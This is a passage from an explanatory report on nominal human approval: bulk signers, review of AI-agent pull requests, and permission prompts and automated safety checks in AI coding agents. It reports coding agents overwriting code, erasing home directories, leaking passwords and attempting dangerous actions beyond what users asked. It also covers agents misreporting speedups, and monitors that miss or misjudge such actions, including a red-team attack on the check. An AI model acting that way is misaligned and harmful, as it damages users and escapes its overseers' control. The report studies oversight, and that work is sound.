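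All three organisations had a rule or job description that called for real review. The working procedure is better evidence of what they intended, because it determines what the signer sees on screen, how many items she has to clear and whether anyone notices if she opens a file. When a company measures only speed, careful reading makes a signer look like a poor worker.

Cigna could better defend its denials by pointing to its preset list of diagnoses that justify a vitamin D test than by saying that its doctors read quickly. If the list is sound, a doctor who reads each file may add little. Cigna says Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, refuses wrongly coded claims in a similar way, but ProPublica replies that Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds. An insurer could openly rely on such a list, have doctors examine it closely and check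 a sample of the refusals. But it would then have to tell patients that software had made the decision, whereas van Terheyden's letter bore a doctor's signature.

The remedies for tired reviewers would do little in these cases. Rest breaks and feedback help people who are trying to find problems. Planted errors would reveal that nobody was looking, but they would not give a Cigna doctor access to the patient's file. Extra time would not help a signer whose employer does not want her to use it. The organisation would have to change what she sees and how it judges her work, or stop requiring her signature. Some laws now require that human review be meaningful.

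### How the signature moves the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how blame falls on the nearest human operator. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Their control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Elish compares the operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that here a person absorbs the damage and protects the technology's reputation.

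A bulk signer takes on responsibility in advance, whereas the operators were blamed only after the accident. Stephan's affidavits stated that he personally knew the facts, which made him responsible for any falsehood in them. Cigna's letters presented a failed code match as a doctor's medical judgment. The Israeli army defends itself by saying that its analysts make the decisions, so if a strike kills the wrong person, the analyst who approved it is the obvious person to blame. The executives and commanders who chose the software and set the pace do not appear in the record of any single decision. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

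Blame sometimes passed from the signers to their companies. Stephan got the nickname, but the mortgage companies paid for the settlement, and Cigna's patients sued the company rather than its doctors. Elish writes about public perception rather than legal liability, but one of her examples helps explain why the companies were blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The public likewise learned of the mortgage and Cigna cases as general practices, documented by testimony or internal records. With 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's denials looked like company policy rather than one doctor's mistake.

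Some of the signers were less helpless than the people in Elish's cases. The operators at Three Mile Island did not know that their instruments were misleading them, whereas Stephan swore to the contents of files he knew he had not read. His employer was responsible for a procedure that depended on false oaths, but that did not remove his own responsibility for swearing them.

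## Code review before and after AI-written code

A programmer who reviews a colleague's code can see everything that changed, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without seeing patients' records. On public projects, anyone can look up who commented on a change, who approved it and when. Researchers have used these review histories to study what happens to review when AI agents write the code.

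Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub. A programmer who wants to change a project edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which describes the change and shows every added and removed line. Automated tests usually run first. Reviewers can then comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve. Someone with permission either merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the project, or closes it.

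Automated tests catch changes that break something they cover. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers have traditionally judged the rest: whether the design is sound, the names are clear and the change does what was asked, and what else it might affect. Their main difficulty is working out why the author made the change. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, so a nominal approval can leave a project with code that only its author understands.

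In 1976 Michael Fagan described a formal code inspection in which a trained moderator led a meeting, and he reported that such inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. Later studies found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone, and that groups found about as many whether or not they met. Many programmers gave up the meetings, which saved time but also removed a chance for colleagues to notice that someone had not read the code. Today a reviewer can approve a pull request by writing "LGTM", short for "looks good to me".

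### Two hundred lines at a time

Some widely repeated limits on how much code a person should review come from a study at Cisco, the network equipment company. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to the company's teleconferencing software before it entered the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear Software, which made the review tool they used, ran the study and finished it in May 2006.

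In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear reported that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines, and it recommended an absolute maximum of 400. According to a passage from the study that Conley quotes on his blog, reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Smart Bear thought that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

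The developers evidently did not keep to these limits. The study's totals work out to an average of 1,280 lines per review, although a few very large changes may have raised that average.

Defects found per line is an imperfect measure of review quality because it also depends on how many defects the code contained, which nobody at Cisco knew. Large changes may include a lot of routine code with few defects. Reviewers may also read faster when the code is simple. In both cases the figure would fall even if the reviewers were just as careful.

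A low defect figure can reflect a hurried reviewer, a careful author or safe code. Smart Bear found that when authors annotated their changes before the review, reviewers found hardly any defects. The company took this as good news, because writing the notes had led authors to find their own mistakes. It considered whether the notes had made reviewers less critical, but rejected that explanation after examining 300 of these reviews. Jason Cohen, the company's founder, also told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that a high figure marks risky code.

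The Cisco results fit the model of a reviewer with six hours, in which less time per item means a lower detection rate, but they cannot show what share of defects a hurried reviewer misses. The limits of 200 to 400 lines are reasonable rules of thumb, though they are based on one company's product and come from a vendor with a tool to sell.

### Who is presumed to have read the code

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared pull requests written with and without AI agents in the same projects over the same period. They started from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests made with five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They classed these pull requests as the work of AI alone if a bot account opened them, or of a person with AI help if a person's account did. The table leaves out pull requests that were still open.

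| Written by | Closed pull requests | Share merged | Merged ones with no comment or review from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8,596 | 55% | 2% | 2.4 days |
| A person with AI help | 23,765 | 81% | 79% | 10 hours |
| A person without an AI agent | 169,250 | 83% | 20% | 3.1 days |

The contrast was sharpest among people with no earlier code in the project. Other people commented on or reviewed 77% of the merged pull requests these newcomers made without AI, but only 13% of those they made with an agent. The pull requests made with an agent took about four hours to merge on average. One would expect a newcomer's AI-written code to get more attention than a regular contributor's.

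One explanation is that projects treat a person's name on a pull request as a sign that somebody has checked the code. When an agent works alone, nobody has vouched for its code, so someone on the project looks at it. If that is right, the arrangement works only when the named person has read the code. That person may instead be relying on the project's reviewers to catch mistakes, in which case nobody reads it.

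However, part of the contrast comes from the researchers' decision to ignore comments by whoever opened the pull request. If an agent opens it from its own account, the developer who assigned the task counts as another person, so even a single instruction from her to the agent counts as human attention. If she opens it from her own account, her comments don't count. She may also have read and corrected the code before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

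How often reviewers ask for changes or make them also varies by agent. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent pull requests by hand. In 79% of them, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or edited the code. Reviewers had done one or the other in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 from Codex. Codex commits its code under the developer's own name, so its work probably makes up much of the group that Gao classed as people with AI help.

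Gao and colleagues suggest that people may mainly give agents easy tasks, which need less review, but they did not examine the tasks. They also did not link different usernames belonging to one person, so some apparent newcomers may be regular contributors. Many submitters had authority over the project, because they merged their own work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter had merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. Those pull requests may not have had a reviewer.

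Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of attempts to make software run faster, reports that among pull requests without formal approval, projects merged 12% of those from agents and 61% of those from people.

### Changes that nobody discussed

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied 4,762 pull requests by AI agents that popular Python projects had merged or closed without comment. Codex had written 4,557 of them, and projects merged 95.7% of those. Because there was no discussion to read, the researchers used software to analyze the code before and after each change and see whether the rejected changes were worse than the merged ones.

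They found little difference between merged and rejected changes. Both usually left the number of security weaknesses unchanged and more often made the code more complicated than simpler. The clearest gap was in code quality warnings, which rose in 46.6% of the rejected Codex changes and 29.8% of the merged ones. Based on these figures, projects rejected about 6.6% of the Codex changes that added warnings and 3.3% of the others. Merged changes were therefore only about 2% less likely to have added warnings than all submitted changes.

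The decisions were close to nominal by that measure, but it is a poor one because the most common warnings concerned duplicated code and overlong lines, which few maintainers would consider grounds for rejection. A maintainer might have checked carefully that each change worked and still have accepted the long lines.

Rejections are also hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues also read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 36%. Another 31% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33% had no visible reason. A project's high rejection rate for agent pull requests may therefore come from closing duplicate or inactive ones, in which case it would be a poor measure of how many faults the project catches.

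The absence of comments is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. But in projects for which they also had human pull requests, the figure was 29% for agent pull requests and 35% for human ones. People took part in the review of 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Much of the 61% therefore reflects which projects use agents rather than how a given project treats their pull requests.

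These human figures are much lower than Gao's. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone had approved it, and their human sample was far smaller. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The researchers tried to separate real criticism from remarks like "LGTM" but gave up because the people labelling the comments disagreed too often, so some of the reviews they counted may have been nominal.

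### More reviews, but perhaps lighter ones

The share of agents' work that goes unreviewed has been falling. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests from 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, close to the steady figure of about 14% for pull requests written by humans. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

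Projects that skipped reviews seemed to choose which ones to skip. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes. That is a sensible way to use limited time, but reviewers rely on tests to catch faults in the rest of the code, so a weak test that nobody reads can let later mistakes through.

Agents' pull requests get either less or more independent review than people's, depending on who counts as the author. Averaged across projects, someone other than the submitter took part in reviewing 48% of human pull requests and 25% of agents'. In another 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person involved was the one who had assigned the task to the agent. If that person counts as the author, agents' code gets about half as much independent review as human code. Treating the agent as the author and that person as its reviewer raises the agents' figure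 to 66%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

People can review more often without reviewing more carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval, rather than in comments or a request for changes, rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Requests for changes fell by half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of each reviewer's reviews.

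The researchers think reviewers were approving out of habit. They point out that the agents' pull requests had not become smaller, and that approvals of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, although for any one reviewer the two increase together, so they are hard to separate.

Another possibility is that the agents improved, since all of them received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had come to trust better code would approve more often but inspect it just as closely, so they take the fall in comments as a sign of habit. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Without a measure of code quality, the data cannot show whether reviewers were tired or well informed. The same difficulty arises with doctors who override more drug alerts as the months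 pass.

Yu's and Agarwal's results may both be right. The periods they cover overlap by only a few months, and more pull requests could get a review while each review becomes lighter. There is also evidence that agents' code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

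### Longer queues and more skipped reviews

Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, has data from inside companies that outside researchers can seldom see. Its *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI tool use with its two quarters of highest use. From the first pair to the second, merges without any review rose by 31.3%. The median time a pull request spent in review became 5.4 times as long, and the median wait for a first review became 2.6 times as long. Agents opened fewer than 1% of these pull requests, so the figures mostly concern people who write code with AI help.

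The data come from a vendor, and the report recommends the kind of monitoring the vendor sells. It includes only measures that were significantly correlated with AI use, which leaves out anything that stayed the same. It gives no starting levels, so unreviewed merges might have risen from 2% to under 3% of the total or from 30% to 39%. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges instead of their share, part of the rise reflects more merging. Merges per developer grew by 16.2%, so the share would have risen by about 13%.

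Reviews can take longer even when people skip more of them. Suppose a team submits 100 changes a week, merges 10 without review and can review the other 90. With AI tools, it submits 120 changes a week, but can still review only 90. If it now skips 13 reviews a week, about 30% more than before, 107 changes still need review and the queue grows by 17 a week. After ten weeks, 170 changes are waiting, nearly two weeks' work. The team would have to skip 30 reviews a week to stop the queue from growing.

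Waiting for review gives developers a reason to bypass the queue, especially with small or urgent changes. The changes still in the queue are larger and take longer to review, which raises the median review time even if no reviewer slows down. Faros reports that the average pull request grew by 51%.

A longer time in review also doesn't mean that reviewers read more. The time includes nights, hours the reviewer spends on other work, and hours the author spends making corrections. Among Yu's reviewers, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as they wrote fewer comments. In the earlier model, the reviewer with six hours gave every item a little less attention as the number of items grew. A software team can also leave some changes waiting and approve others unread, so its average review time may rise while scrutiny falls.

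### Whether unreviewed code fails more often

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked merged code in 182 projects. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed or removed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people. The best predictor of which projects' agent code fared worse was the share of all pull requests that a project merged without review. For every ten percentage points more in that share, the rate at which later work changed or removed agents' lines, relative to the rate for human lines, was about 6% higher.

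This is the most direct evidence that skipping review is harmful, but it is weak. The 6% figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12%. The measure counts every later change to a line, including improvements as well as repairs. The comparison is also between projects, so it does not show that the unreviewed changes were the ones that needed more work. A project that skips reviews may also have weaker tests or less experienced maintainers.

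Data on individual pull requests give conflicting answers about how review relates to later fixes. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that were repaired by another one within 30 days. In the same projects and period, the odds that a merged pull request needed such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's, although the rates were low, at 3.7% and 2.3%. Across all projects, the agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than those that didn't. But within a single project, and for changes of similar size, a pull request with ten times as much review activity, including comments, had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix.

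Review surely did not cause those faults, since difficult changes draw more comments from reviewers and are also more likely to break. Similarly, when developers skip review for a project's simplest changes, unreviewed code looks safer than it would if they skipped reviews at random. A fault also counts only if someone notices and repairs it, and developers who rarely look at their project's code may notice fewer.

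*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that whether agents' code appears to last as long as people's can depend on choices such as how to follow a line that moves to another file, or whether to include code copied from elsewhere. Faros reports that production incidents per merged pull request more than tripled as teams used more AI. It also reports that monthly incidents rose by 58% and merges per developer by 16%, which on their own would imply that incidents per merged pull request rose by about 36%, and the published figures do not explain the gap.

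Rerunning merged code is a more reliable check than waiting for complaints. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 changes that agents claimed made software faster and that had been accepted and merged. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the software slower, and nearly half of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that their tests did not cover. The study does not compare reviewers with ample time to reviewers with little, so it can't show whether haste was to blame.

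### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted faults in code and varied how many changes each human reviewer had to review. Without one, nobody can say how much a programmer's detection rate falls when she reviews 40 pull requests a day instead of 10.

A test of AI reviewers comes closest in design. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write scientific software. Its developers planted 65 defects in copies of the code and mixed in 69 changes with no planted defect. Automated checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the defects. The developers tried several models as the reviewer, which caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them. The model that caught 46 would have looked almost perfect in a test with only planted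 defects, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 other changes. Most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses.

An experiment on people would need the same mixture, with reviewers randomly assigned to light and heavy loads. The planted faults would have to be as varied and as rare as real ones, because variety and rarity both affected detection in the laboratory searches.

The experiment would take many hours of reviewing because the planted faults have to be rare. Researchers would need about 100 planted faults in each group to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence. If 2% of the changes contained one, each group would have to review about 5,000 changes, which would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes each. A large software company could run the experiment with less extra work because its programmers already review thousands of changes a month.

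## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Some programmers decide dozens of times a day whether an AI coding agent may take its next action. Researchers have studied this decision in an experiment with planted dangers. The agent works on the programmer's computer with her access rights, so a wrong command can delete her files or expose her passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that such damage may never show in the finished code, where a reviewer could find it.

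Coding agents differ in which actions need the user's approval. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, its coding agent Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to run a program or delete a folder). OpenAI's Codex could change files in the project folder without asking but asked before reading files elsewhere, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

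*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Zhong et al., 2026) observes that most prompts show the raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a list of changed lines would. The paper reproduces a prompt that Codex showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt contained a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could approve the script and also choose not to be asked about that kind of command again. A short command can be just as hard to judge if it runs a script, because the command does not show what the script will do.

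In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said he had to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Anthropic warns in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue, and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. A high rate is to be expected, though, if most commands are safe.

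### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic therefore measured the detection rate directly, in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

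Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that can replace the user's approval. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

The table shows how much risk remains after approval, assuming that one command in a hundred is dangerous and nobody rejects a safe one.

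| Who approves | Dangerous commands blocked | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0% | 1.00% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.95% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.87% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 0.83% |
| The automated check | 89% | 0.11% |

The testers' approvals were thus close to nominal, and they were even weaker evidence of safety if testers sometimes rejected safe commands. Anthropic did not publish how often that happened. If testers rejected 3% of safe commands, about the share of all prompts that ordinary users reject, a command approved after 50 prompts would have a 0.98% chance of being dangerous.

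The fall from 17% to 5% resembles the vigilance decrement, but fatigue during the session explains few of the misses. If testers had blocked 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, preventing only about 36 of the 910 misses. Most testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. They may already have had a habit of approving commands from months of using agents, or not have expected a dangerous one, or not have understood what it would do.

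The size of the fall is also uncertain. Anthropic's post does not say whether the study chose the position of the planted command at random. If it did not, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who would have missed it at any point. The post also doesn't give the number of testers at each stage. If no stage had a refusal rate above 17%, the late group had at most about 300 testers, so the 5% figure comes from 15 refusals or fewer.

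The testers had less reason to be careful than users do at work, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Their expertise is also unclear, and someone who can't read shell commands would miss a dangerous one even when paying close attention. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "developers" in the caption of a chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

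Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the results to justify making the automated check its default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about customers, reports that the check also lets Claude work nine times longer between interruptions. Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that people asked to click "OK" every few steps would miss dangerous commands. But he pointed out that the automated check still let 11% through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment with planted commands.

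### People who caught more than half

The closest independent experiment had a much better result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and only about 6% of the actions the task required.

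At that rate, an approval more than halves the odds that an action is unwanted. The true figure may be better, because 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them may have wanted it to.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and the participants spent about eight seconds on each. Unwanted actions made up 39% of the total, so people who had denied one had reason to expect another. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most, but they show that asking for permission one action at a time does not always make approval nominal.

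Programmers' accounts of their own habits fall between the two results. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overestimate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably below 48%.

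People who are careful in one kind of review are not reliably careful in another. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, from reading secret files to using the internet. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had discarded more than half of the 583 responses, mostly because people had answered too quickly, so the remaining answers also deserve some caution.

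Knowing about the danger did not help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

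### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a written plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The company sees this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

Plans come up less often than commands, so users have more time for each. But Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests is not enough. In a second group, an automated check approved eight harmless actions and left ten prompts, including all seven unwanted actions. The 44 people in this group blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than the group that was asked about all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance and saw 11 prompts on average. When an unwanted action reached them, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action.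 All three groups saw few prompts, so the experiment cannot show what happens when prompts are cut from hundreds to ten.

Rejecting a plan also has more effect than rejecting a command. If a user rejects a command, the agent may try to do the same thing another way, but rejecting a plan changes the direction of the whole task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action. Until they do, a careful reader gains more from studying the plan than from studying each command.

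Plans are also easier to read because they use ordinary language and explain the purpose of the work. Some indirect evidence suggests that readable information helps. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and reading secret files, though those developers may just be more careful people.

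But plans may need changing more often than commands. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsuitable, users who judged every one correctly would reject them at the rates Anthropic observed. Developers' reasons for stepping in support this explanation. In the same survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, found that users also pushed back on the agent's finished work after roughly 46% of prompts, which is not far from the 39% rejection rate for plans.

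Much of the gap therefore probably reflects disagreement about how to do the work rather than greater alertness to danger. A user can reject a plan as too complicated and still overlook a step that would erase a database. To compare the two kinds of approval, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans as well as in prompts. A plan also does not list every command the agent will later run, so even a user who reads it carefully has not approved each of those commands.

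### Users who no longer see the prompts

Many Claude Code users have turned off at least some of its permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that allowed certain shell commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Some of these rules allowed any shell command, and many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

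The 97% approval rate excludes all of this because it covers only the prompts that people saw. Users who still received prompts were presumably more cautious than those who had turned them off, yet they approved nearly everything.

Turning off the prompts is not always careless. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where the agent can reach only what the user has put there. Anthropic does not say how many of the sessions without checks were isolated. In those sessions it is at least clear that no person approves the individual commands, whereas approving a prompt without reading it leaves a record of approval.

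Zhong and colleagues looked for the consequences in 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, somebody was harmed. The others described attacks that researchers demonstrated or weaknesses that could lead to harm. Agents had overwritten source code, erased home directories and leaked passwords. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved irreversible losses.

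User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a real decision, with six reports in both groups. The researchers found failures of the AI model in 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software's safeguards in 218, and most cases had more than one cause.

These reports show how the damage happens but not how often, because people don't write about the thousands of sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also can't show that automatic approval made damage more likely. It featured in 28% of the reports, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions begin with checks switched off, so prompts may be absent about as often in disasters as in ordinary sessions. The comparison is crude, because the reports cover 13 products and a longer period. But if prompts prevented most accidents,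 automatic approval would probably feature in a much larger share of the reports.

### A second model in place of the user

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. The company announced in October that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option.

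In auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, an AI model reviews the actions most likely to do harm. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, skip this review. For everything else, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass blocks actions when in doubt, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

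In the August experiment, the check's detection rate stayed flat as sessions went on. Requiring human approval as well would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers blocked just six of the 116 planted commands that the check allowed.

Agents' real mistakes seem harder to catch than the planted commands were. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

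In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The testers in the August experiment presumably hadn't asked for anything like the planted commands, so this mistake would rarely have occurred there. The 89% figure may therefore be too high for everyday work, although Anthropic had also improved the check by the time of the experiment.

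Outside tests have had mixed results. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the check in a project with Anthropic, and the miss rate on its attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found much higher miss rates. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that they reached 81%.

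In March, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's staff. The payroll company Gusto found a block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the check is "doing real work". But at a 0.4% false alarm rate, about 10% of 25-action sessions would contain a block even if no action was dangerous. The number of blocks, like the number of approvals, therefore does not show how many dangerous actions the check caught.

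Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode for such work and checks each action himself. This advice makes sense only if people read more carefully when they know that a mistake would be serious. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they were more careful when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show whether people would catch more than the automated check when they know that a mistake would be serious.

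In March, Willison objected to relying on an AI model for security at all, because its decisions are not fully predictable. He preferred a sandbox, an isolated environment where fixed rules restrict access to files and network connections. A sandbox limits the damage from a dangerous command even if nobody notices the command. Anthropic replies that users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that it would block access that many tasks need.

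### Fewer serious accidents in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

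Users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic advised people to approve actions by hand when working on production systems. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would include more work where a mistake can do serious harm, so they would result in more such harm even if both kinds of approval worked equally well.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also distort the comparison. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, but suppose it was 1% for manual mode and 3% for auto mode, and that the safety systems missed no serious harm. Serious harm would then occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate overall despite having the lower rate among flagged sessions. With the real shares, readers could at least calculate the rate of detected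 harm per session. To remove the differences between users and tasks, Anthropic would have to assign the two modes at random, which it could do with volunteers.

### Watching instead of approving

People who stop approving individual actions can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something needs correcting.

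The tech news site The Decoder was more sceptical of the same data, writing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rise in interruptions could be a side effect of dropping the prompts, because a turn without them can contain more actions and so more occasions to interrupt. If the average turn grew from five actions to ten, the interruption rate per action would fall slightly, from 1% to 0.9%. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

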